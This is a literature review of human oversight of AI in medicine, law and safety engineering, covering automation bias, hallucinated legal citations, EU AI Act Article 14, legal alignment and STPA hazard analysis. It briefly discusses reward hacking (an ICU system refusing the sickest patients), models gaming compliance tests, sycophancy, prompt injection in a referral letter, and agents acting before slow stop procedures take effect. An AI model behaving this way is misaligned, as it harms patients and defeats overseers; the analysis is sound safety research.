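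Those experiments distinguish two ways of relying too much on a machine. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a commission error means following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, while an omission error means failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. The radiologists who downgraded or upgraded mammograms to fit a false suggestion made commission errors. A doctor who overlooks a tumour because the program didn't mark it makes an omission error, which could be harder to guard against because there is no suggestion to question.

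*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice from an AI system made an accurate decision ten times as likely, presumably meaning a tenfold increase in the odds. Wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were with no help. The article also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. Showing the AI system's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

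Training may not be enough either. Sánchez includes a trial in which erroneous advice from a language model misled physicians who had studied AI literacy. In the randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, however, GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Those with access must have ignored or failed to draw out a lot of good advice. Doctors seem to trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others, and a safeguard that depends on their judgement has to work in both cases.

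*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides the best evidence against widespread automation bias, from a randomised trial in real consultations. The trial tested PreA, a chatbot that helps pass patients from primary care to specialists. If physicians had been copying PreA's assessments, the notes they wrote with its help should have differed from other physicians' notes. But a statistical classifier could hardly tell the two groups of notes apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

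The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's output directly. It is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if PreA usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians, whether or not they relied on it. Measuring automation bias requires cases in which the machine was wrong. Experimenters can create such cases in a simulation, but they can't ethically give false advice to doctors who are treating patients.

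Simulations are also becoming more lifelike. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) had physicians question the patient instead of reading a written case, and tested a voice-based system that made suggestions during the questioning. The paper, too, reports a sign of overreliance.

Sánchez classifies the evidence on automation bias as a "signal", meaning it comes from single studies or from designs that leave other explanations open. The benefits of AI assistance have stronger support. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The AI-supported group also had no more cancers diagnosed between screening rounds than the standard group.

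These findings are compatible, because the damage from automation bias depends on how often the machine is wrong. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right 82.3% of the time after correct suggestions and 45.5% after wrong ones. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, their overall accuracy is

82.3 × (1 − e) + 45.5 × e

With 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, this gives about 71%. If only 2% were wrong, it would give nearly 82%. The second figure assumes the radiologists would behave the same way when errors were rare, which they might not.

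But an attacker who injects an instruction or poisons a model chooses when the model will be wrong, so a low average error rate offers little protection in the cases that matter. The relevant figure for judging a human check on a compromised system is closer to the 45.5%. The experiment didn't involve an attack, and its results may not transfer to prescriptions or software agents.

### Deskilling after routine use

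Clinicians can catch a program's mistakes only if they can do the task without it. The Polish colonoscopy study is a warning that they may lose this ability. Doctors' unassisted detection rate fell by 6 percentage points after AI came into routine use, though the study was only a before-and-after comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT-Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary on AI in bowel-cancer screening, advises caution about the result, and Sánchez also classes it as a signal.

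*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), a prospective trial in Norway, has since taken up the question. It compares doctors with different levels of experience, which matters because a beginner who always has AI might never acquire the skill that an expert could lose. It measures the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This figure is convenient because Norway's national registry already collects it, but it may miss part of the effect. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI came from finding adenomas of 5 mm or less. The Norwegian measure leaves out most growths that small, so it wouldn't show whether doctors had stopped noticing them.

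Even if the Polish result is right, patients as a whole could still be better off. Two randomised trials found that AI raised the share of colonoscopies with at least one adenoma detected by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points. Suppose that AI adds 9 points when it is on and that relying on it costs 6 points when it is off. The gain and the loss cancel out when

9 × (1 − f) = 6 × f

where f is the share of colonoscopies done without AI. This gives f = 0.6, so patients would benefit on average unless doctors worked without AI more than 60% of the time. The figures come from different hospitals and the calculation is only a rough guide. It also counts adenomas, not cancers or deaths, which neither trial measured.

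Averages like this are reasonable for judging a screening programme but less so for judging oversight. A doctor whose job includes spotting the program's failures needs unassisted skill in the cases where the program performs badly, and a gain in other cases doesn't replace it. Chang and colleagues list how prolonged reliance on a model affects diagnostic skill among the questions robustness tests leave open, because nearly all those tests measure a model's response at a single moment.

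### Superintelligence in a radiology journal

Some medical writing on AI safety looks beyond present-day tools to artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass people at almost everything. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* (Ueda, Walston and colleagues, 2025), a review published that November in the *Japanese Journal of Radiology*, explains standard AI alignment concepts to doctors through medical examples. Two of them illustrate reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. One hypothetical system, told to reduce deaths in intensive care, refuses to admit the sickest patients. Another, told to achieve perfect diagnostic accuracy, subjects everyone to every possible scan and biopsy.

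A widely used American program chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Black patients had lower recorded costs than equally ill white patients because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated their needs. Replacing costs with direct measures of illness greatly reduced the bias. In another case, programs that detected pneumonia on X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, and did worse on images from other hospitals.

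These are good examples of systems that pursued the wrong objective or took a shortcut, and they come from outside the toy environments where alignment researchers often study such behaviour. But they don't tell us much about superintelligence. People found the bad cost measure and replaced it, whereas the worry is that a far more capable system might prevent them from doing so. Ueda and colleagues present no new experiments on this, and most of the technical alignment papers they cite date from 2012 to 2017, before modern language models.

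They also rely heavily on general principles of medical ethics, such as patient autonomy and avoiding harm. Ratti, Morrison and Jakab (2025), in *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reviewed 164 recent articles and 20 earlier reviews and concluded that this approach does little to help people design or introduce a particular tool. By that standard, the cost example is more useful than the principles because it identifies a design choice that someone can check.

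### Where three medical papers get their references

The reference lists of these papers give some idea of what medical researchers read about AI safety. The table sorts the works cited in three of the papers by type of venue. Papers listed as preprints count as computing, and "other" covers books, official documents, philosophy journals and general science journals such as *Nature*.

| Venue | Lee and colleagues | Goh and colleagues | Ueda and colleagues |
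|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and health journals | 11 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 60 (56%) |
| AI and computing | 12 (39%) | 19 (68%) | 23 (21%) |
| Other | 8 (26%) | 2 (7%) | 25 (23%) |
| Total | 31 | 28 | 108 |

All three teams drew on computing research, much of it recent and informal. Lee and colleagues cite 8 arXiv preprints, and Goh and colleagues cite 12. The security papers draw on computing research more than the superintelligence review does. Of the 60 medical references in Ueda and colleagues, 15 are to articles in the *Japanese Journal of Radiology* itself.

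The 87 references sampled from the *International AI Safety Report* included no medical journals. Neither that sample nor the three papers were representative, and three papers are too few to establish that doctors read machine-learning research and get no attention in return. The papers were chosen for their subjects, which originated in computing, so they could hardly avoid citing computing research. An experiment on automation bias would probably have a very different reference list. Legal research is nearly absent from all three papers. Only one of their 167 references is to a law review article, which is about a Hippocratic oath for AI.

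## Legal scholarship on AI errors, oversight and liability

Lawyers have worked on two of the problems raised in the medical papers: professionals who pass on a machine's mistakes, and human checks that fail. They also have long experience with a problem that alignment researchers took up more recently, which is how to direct someone who acts for you when you can't foresee everything they will have to decide.

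### Errors in legal research tools

Lawyers look up court decisions and statutes in subscription databases, and the companies that run them now sell AI tools that answer legal questions. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. A model that works from real documents should invent fewer cases, and LexisNexis even guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations.

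Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They preregistered the study, committing to a method before collecting results. They put just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4. Some were about general points of law, and others depended on a particular state or a recent change. Some had a false premise. One, for example, asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority.

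An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals, and correct answers with no supporting source, counted as incomplete. The definition needs to be broader than the everyday sense of a made-up case. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case that set out the test is real, so a lawyer who only checked that it existed would have missed the error.

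The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4. A low hallucination rate did not always make a tool useful. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on about 17%, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

With about 200 questions, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points on the lower rate and six or seven on the higher one. Many of the questions probed known weaknesses, so the rates don't measure how often the products get a lawyer's everyday questions wrong. The products date from 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes a rate of 17% to 33%, but models have improved so much since 2024 that this can't be assumed to hold today, though the scoring method will probably stay useful for longer.

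### Invented citations in court

Invented cases are the easiest of these errors to catch, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the fake citation as AI's best-known legal mistake.

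Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the main record of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Under the rules in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a case normally counts only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side isn't enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

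The database therefore records errors that a judge noticed and wrote about, in countries whose decisions are easy to find. It covers the United States particularly well. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a separate British list. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes both suspected and confirmed cases, so its total isn't comparable with the database's.

Charlotin's count of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had reached 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter, though recent cases may take time to reach the database. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing others punished, or judges may have grown tired of writing about the problem. Even if models invent fewer cases, they may not misread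 real ones less often, and an opponent has to read a case to detect a misreading.

Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That seems fair for the courts as a whole, since American courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year, but the errors can still do individuals considerable harm. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge who warned that they waste the other side's money and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. Some lawyers who filed fake citations still won, because they were right on the merits.

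Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes, so the total is a poor measure of how often lawyers fail to check. But unlike most laboratory tests of language models, the record documents mistakes in real use, where an opponent has a strong reason to look for them and a judge rules on what happened. It also includes lawyers who had a professional duty to check the output and could be punished for errors, but still missed them.

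### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments rely on human oversight as a check when they let officials use algorithms. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for it. Some forbid decisions made by a machine alone, some require that officials remain free to overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds two flaws in these policies.

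The first is that people can't do what the policies assume. An overseer has to follow the algorithm when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but experiments show that people often do the opposite. The evidence from medicine shows both automation bias and doctors ignoring good advice. Explaining the algorithm's output and training its users don't reliably solve the problem.

The second flaw follows from the first. An oversight rule can be worse than having no rule, because the promise of human oversight makes a doubtful algorithm look acceptable, and an agency may then adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

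Green's examples include *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Eric Loomis objected that he could not examine how the program had produced the score used at his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, provided they received written warnings about the program's limits and did not let the score decide the sentence. Green criticizes the court for trusting judges to use their discretion well without good evidence that they could.

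Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but if an agency can't prove that its overseers catch errors, officials will go on making the decisions unaided, and they may make more mistakes than they would with a flawed algorithm. The Swedish mammography trial showed that people and software together can beat the usual practice despite automation bias. Green's argument is strongest where the overseer's ability to catch errors is the main reason for thinking the system safe. This is true of many proposals to have a person approve an AI agent's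 riskier actions, although Green was writing about government algorithms, not agents.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has since made human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and asylum decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

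None of this has been tested in practice yet. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the high-risk rules in 2026. An annotated online text of *Article 14* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly postponed this problem instead of fixing it.

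Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, worry instead that the duty falls on the wrong party. Article 14 binds the provider, who designs the system and writes the instructions. But automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and task complexity, which are mostly up to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading the two articles together, so that deployers must address the bias as far as they control its causes.

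Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will try to meet the duty by adding a warning to the manual. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, so they think it should require measures that actually make automation bias less likely. This would bring the law closer to Green's demand for evidence, but a regulator would then have to prove that a measure had failed. One bad decision isn't proof that the overseer was biased, since people also make mistakes for other reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps to see whether an overseer had approved decisions too quickly to have thought about them.

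Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and an AI system picks four of the men and three of the women for interview. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will be less than 80% of the highest group's. The women's rate is 75% of the men's (0.30 ÷ 0.40), so the list breaks that promise. The employer may still think the process was fair, and EU discrimination law gives less weight to such statistics than to context. If an overseer approves the list, it is unclear whether this shows automation bias or good judgement.

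A provider could also satisfy the rule by nudging overseers to distrust the system. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred occasional human error to a loss of human control. That preference could harm applicants whom a distrustful overseer wrongly rejects.

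### Defences of well-designed oversight

The best replies to Green concede much of the evidence but question what oversight is for. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give three reasons to keep a person involved: the person may catch errors and bias, can take responsibility where an AI system can't, and can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. For example, a teacher might extend a deadline after learning that a failing student is caring for siblings at home. Corrêa and colleagues accept that overseers may lack time or knowledge, or may trust the system too much, but still think the extra safeguard is preferable from a regulator's point of view. They find that the Act does not fully support these aims, partly because it gives too little detail on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

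Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, develops a similar position in a chapter on Article 14. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the chapter and a related podcast. Fink argues that effective oversight depends on the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. It works best when an organisation decides in advance what the overseer should do and picks a task that people do well. She doesn't think people are good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but she thinks they are better at giving someone affected by a decision a proper hearing.

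This is a good answer to Green for public services. If a tax office uses an algorithm, a citizen may reasonably want a person to hear an objection, even if that person is no better than the algorithm at calculating tax. The answer helps much less when an AI agent is about to delete a database, because nobody needs a hearing and the overseer is useful only for catching the mistake, which Green and Fink both think people do badly. The responsibility argument is also weaker than it looks, because a civil servant with ten seconds per case can take the blame for a bad decision without having had a real chance to prevent it. Fink describes such arrangements as setting the person up for failure.

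### Legal ideas for directing AI agents

Some legal scholars think law can help with the design of AI systems themselves, as well as with the rules for their makers and users. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and sorts it into three approaches. The first is to make AI systems obey the law as if they were people, so that a coding agent doesn't hack a server and a trading agent doesn't use inside information. The second is to interpret a model's instructions with the methods judges use for unclear rules. The third is to borrow legal structures for relationships in which one party has to trust another.

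Agency law is probably the clearest example of such a structure. It governs people who act for someone else, such as employees and brokers. Kolt and colleagues use the case of an AI assistant that carries out financial transactions, and their proposal amounts to five steps:

1. The user can't foresee every choice, so the assistant needs some discretion.
2. Agency law supplies limits on that discretion. An agent must stay within the authority granted, avoid conflicts of interest and sometimes ask for clarification.
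3. Developers turn these limits into technical constraints, such as blocking certain transactions unless the user has explicitly approved them.
4. Researchers put the assistant in unfamiliar situations and measure how often it exceeds its authority and how often it asks.
5. Regulators require the assistant to disclose conflicts of interest, as the law already requires of certain professionals.

Agency law covers more than the permissions software engineers already use to restrict what programs can do. It has rules on when an agent may hand work to a sub-agent, which matters when one AI system can start several others. It can also bind the principal to a deal the agent had no permission to make, if the other party reasonably believed the agent had permission. An access-control system that records only what the user allowed doesn't cover that case.

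Some agents also owe a fiduciary duty of loyalty and must act in the other person's best interests, not for their own gain. Applied to AI, this duty would rule out an assistant that recommends a worse product because the assistant's developer earns a commission. It might also give developers a better target than user approval, which a model can win through sycophancy. Loyalty sometimes requires an adviser to tell a client that the plan is bad.

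Methods of interpretation matter because developers write many instructions in general terms. Suppose a developer includes "respect privacy" in the system prompt, the standing instructions to a model, and a user asks the model to identify the owners of anonymous accounts from public information. A literal reading might allow this because the information is public. A lawyer would ask what the instruction was meant to protect and how similar cases were decided, and would probably conclude that the model should refuse. Kolt and colleagues cite one study that has already applied legal rules of interpretation to the principles in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models with written principles.

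AI developers have used some legal texts more directly. Anthropic's original constitution for its Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, though the revised version doesn't, and OpenAI's specification requires models to comply with applicable laws. Most of the rest is a research agenda. The financial assistant and the privacy instruction are hypothetical, and Kolt and colleagues say tests of legal alignment are at an early stage.

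### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Many legal rules depend on a person's state of mind. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and it isn't clear what would count as intention in a language model. Rules can also be too weak or too strict for machines. Conduct that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when a million agents do it at once. Lawmakers wrote many rules expecting people to break them sometimes, so a self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, might be worse than one that occasionally did.

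Agency law is also hard to apply to AI systems because a human agent who cheats a client may lose money, a job or a licence, but AI systems aren't legal persons and nobody can sue them. Kolt and colleagues hope that developers can build systems that treat the law as a standard for their conduct instead of an obstacle to avoid. They admit that a system might follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, or do well on compliance tests by breaking the law in ways that are hard to detect. Alignment researchers know this problem as reward hacking. Legal alignment may give them a better-written objective, but they would still need a way to make a model pursue it.

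The law also permits a lot of harmful behaviour, and some laws are unjust. For these reasons, Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, to be combined with other methods.

### Liability as an incentive

Since courts can't punish the machine, liability has to work through the people and companies behind it. American judges have a well-known test for negligence, from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution and

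B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safety check costs $300,000 and would remove a 1% chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000, so a developer who skips the check is negligent.

But if the developer has only $20 million, that is the most it can pay. Its expected loss is then 1% of $20 million, or $200,000, so it saves money by skipping the check. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy: awarding punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Companies would then pay for part of the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. The proposal works only if such warning accidents happen, courts can estimate how much worse they could have been, and someone can trace the harm to a particular developer.

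Kolt and colleagues treat liability as a separate subject that complements legal alignment. A company that has to pay for its agent's unlawful acts has a reason to build an agent that avoids them.

### Why technical readers find legal work hard to use

Many legal articles offer a reading of a text, whereas a machine-learning paper usually offers a result that others can try to reproduce. Laux and Ruschemeier's claim that deployers must deal with automation bias rests on a reading of how Article 14 fits with Article 26, which they call possible and, in their view, plausible. A court could reject that reading without showing that they had made a mistake. A developer who wants to know what to build learns that the right measures depend on the case, which is probably true but hard to turn into software.

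Such conclusions also apply only in certain places and for a limited time. *Loomis* binds courts in Wisconsin, and the AI Act doesn't govern an American hospital with no business in Europe. For an agent that works online, it may be unclear whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues say it could depend on the location of the servers, the developer, the user or the people affected. The Digital Omnibus shows how quickly an article on a new statute can go out of date.

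Experiments are rare in this literature. Magesh and Surani ran one, and Green's evidence includes some of Green's own experiments, but the articles on Article 14 are based mainly on texts and earlier research. They can still be useful to a technical reader. A single footnote in Laux and Ruschemeier cites studies of automation bias in medicine, the military, recruitment, national security and public administration. These two lawyers used the experimental literature better on this point than the doctors who wrote about model security.

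### Whether technical authors cite legal scholarship

Kolt and colleagues write that AI alignment has "generally overlooked" law. They know both fields, but they didn't count citations, and they have an interest in presenting their own field as neglected. The citation figures for language technology and the sample of references from the *International AI Safety Report* support their claim but don't prove it. There is still no direct count of how often AI safety papers cite legal scholarship, and the main databases' patchy coverage of law reviews would make one difficult.

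The survey by Kolt and colleagues does combine law and computer science. Its 17 authors include law professors and computer scientists, among them Stephen Casper, a lead author of the Singapore Consensus. It was reviewed on OpenReview, a website that machine-learning venues use, and has a glossary for readers without legal training. Of the first 23 works in its alphabetical reference list, five are law review articles and three are machine-learning papers or preprints. Because the team was mixed, this doesn't show whether technical researchers cite law when they write without lawyers.

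Posting legal articles where technical researchers already look may make them easier to find. Green's article appeared in a law journal, *Computer Law & Security Review*, but is also on arXiv under computer science. The articles by Magesh and Surani and by Laux and Ruschemeier are on arXiv too. These are among the easiest legal articles for a machine-learning researcher to find, so they are a poor guide to how visible the rest of legal scholarship is.

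## Safety engineering and human-factors research

Doctors have tested how clinicians respond to bad advice, and lawyers have worked out who must oversee a system and who is liable when it does harm. Engineers add procedures for finding out how a system could hurt someone before it does. They also treat the people and organisations around a machine as parts of the system, whereas testing a language model on its own leaves them out. On the Engineering Conception of AI safety, the whole field consists of applying these methods to AI.

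### Accidents without a broken part

Many older methods start with parts that can break. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part or step could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the three scores and gives priority to the failures with the highest results. FMEA suits parts such as pumps and brake pads, but it can miss accidents in which every part works as intended.

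*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut off its engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors in the legs were supposed to detect the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

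In another example, a rental company's anti-theft device brought car ferries in Washington state to a standstill. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, so it disabled the company's cars during the crossing and nobody could drive them ashore.

System safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such accidents. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of the whole system, which depends on how machines, people and organisations interact. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a widely used method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Its basic unit is a control loop, in which a controller (a person or a program) has a picture of the thing it controls, chooses actions based on that picture and updates it from feedback. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) also explains the loop with the example of a crashing lander, whose software acted correctly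 based on the picture it had, but that picture was false.

The approach also fits medicine. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites a report in which medical physicists found that errors in radiation therapy came more often from workflow and process than from equipment and software.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes of accidents that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they teach the method, and the comparisons they cite are presentations at MIT's own workshops on it, so independent tests would be more convincing.

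### A hazard analysis of an AI assistant that drafts prescriptions

In a hypothetical clinic, a language model reads a patient's record and drafts a prescription. A physician approves, changes or rejects the draft, and a pharmacist then checks the prescription and dispenses the drug. A committee decides which model to use and when to update it. The steps below follow Leveson and Thomas.

The team begins by identifying losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system can't accept. Here, a loss could be a patient's death or injury, or an illness left untreated.

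Next come the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. The clinic has at least two:

- H1: A patient receives a drug or dose that is dangerous for that patient.
- H2: A patient does not receive a necessary drug in time.

"The model makes up a dose" is not on the list because it is only one possible cause of H1. A team that started with that cause could easily overlook other ways a patient might get a dangerous drug. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint the system has to enforce, such as "patients must not receive drugs that are dangerous for them".

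The team then maps who controls what, and what information each controller gets back.

| Controller | Actions | Information received |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Chooses, configures and updates the assistant | Incident reports |
| Physician | Requests a draft, then approves, changes or rejects it | The draft, the record, the patient's own account |
| Assistant | Writes the draft | The record and the physician's request |
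| Pharmacist | Dispenses the drug or sends the prescription back | The prescription and a summary of the record |

The table shows a gap in reporting. If a pharmacist spots a bad prescription and phones the physician, the two of them may fix it without filing a report, and the committee would go on believing that the assistant works well.

For every action in the table, the team looks for situations in which it would create a hazard. There are four ways this can happen, shown here for the physician's approval:

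| How the action goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The physician leaves a draft for an urgent antibiotic unapproved | H2 |
| Taken when it is dangerous | The physician approves penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy | H1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The physician approves a dose before seeing a blood test that shows kidney failure | H1 |
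| Lasts too long or stops too soon | A repeat prescription stays valid after the patient's kidneys start to fail | H1 |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete, but an analysis that uses them can still be incomplete because the team may not think of every example of each type.

The last step is to find out why each unsafe action might happen. The physician might approve penicillin for an allergic patient for several reasons:

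- The allergy appears only in a scanned letter. The assistant reads only typed text, but the physician assumes it has read everything.
- A prompt injection in a referral letter has made the model leave out the allergy.
- The physician has seen hundreds of good drafts and now approves most of them within seconds.

A patient could also get the penicillin if the software sent the draft to the pharmacy before the physician rejected it. Leveson and Thomas have teams check for bad decisions and for correct decisions that nobody carries out.

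The list includes both a cyberattack and a physician's habits, and this breadth is probably STPA's most useful addition to the medical research. The medical papers on model security relied on a clinician's approval as a defence, but a team using STPA would have to consider how that approval could fail.

The clinic would also have to find out whether the pharmacist's check is independent of the physician's. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous drafts. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of dangerous drafts get past both. But if both rely on the assistant's summary, they may miss the same ones. If the summary hides the danger in 5% of cases and each independently misses 10% of the rest, about 6% get through (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). The clinic could therefore require the pharmacist to check allergies in the original record.

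Pharmacists may not have time to check prescriptions thoroughly. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes the growing pressure on them to work quickly. It cites a study in which a model and a physician together caught more medication errors than either did alone. Using the model to check prescriptions instead of drafting them might therefore be safer, provided the physician doesn't just rely on the model to find errors.

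*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) analyses a similar arrangement, in which a clinician uses a program to diagnose disease. It identifies 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them, and gives six design guidelines, such as showing how reliable the program is. One hazard it lists is that the clinician relies too heavily on the program. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, this is a cause of a hazard rather than a hazard, because it concerns one part of the system. Reversing it gives the constraint that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the program, which is too vague to test.

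Hagiwara and colleagues also propose warning the clinician when two methods of explaining the program's diagnosis highlight different parts of an image. They count an overlap of 40% or less as low agreement, and on 40 images of skin lesions the highlighted areas overlapped by only 13% on average. Since the scores varied little, the warning would appear on nearly every image, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. The paper's example of a worrying disagreement scored 36%, well above the average. The researchers have built a prototype but not yet tested it with clinicians.

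### From company interviews to loss of control

In 2022, many people whose job was to assess AI risks were still unfamiliar with these methods. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who did this work at six companies. They introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre to explain FMEA and a surgical technique to explain STPA, and then asked for first impressions.

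The interviewees liked the structure, because their own procedures varied from project to project, but they doubted that their companies would adopt it. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Some wondered how the methods would work for a system with many uses or no defined use, such as a large language model. The interviewees had no expertise in safety engineering, so the study is better evidence about company culture than about whether the methods work. Anyone who wants to use FMEA will need instructions from another source, because Rismani and colleagues' summary reverses the detection scale and would give easily detected failures a higher risk score.

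*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both methods to the development of text-to-image models. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) used three case studies and a trial with graduate students to develop an STPA guideline for AI, and concluded that STPA's steps apply readily to AI systems.

More recent work deals with loss of control, a central topic of AI safety in the narrow sense. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) start from Leveson's theory that accidents happen when controls no longer keep a system within its safe limits. They list the ways AI could make each part of a simple control loop fail, and turn the list into a set of prompts for risk managers, which they demonstrate on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their framework does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents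 or systems that modify their own training, which are among the cases that worry AI safety researchers most.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an imaginary but typical AI company that lets an AI agent write code for its own software. They based the company on public documents and analysed it with three methods.

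An initial check of the companies' published safety plans for missing responsibilities found about 50 gaps. For example, the plans named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could restrict it. The companies may well have such a person without saying so publicly.

Researchers using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) found ways for safeguards to fail even when nothing is broken. For example, an alert might wait in a queue, and the decision to stop an AI agent might then have to go through the company's procedures. By the time staff order the agent to stop, it may already have done the damage.

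The third method, functional resonance analysis, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to the rules and switch off alarms that never catch anything, while the same number of reviewers check more and more code. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressures cause all of them, so the safeguards weaken together. The agent's code also gradually becomes the standard for human review and testing of its later code.

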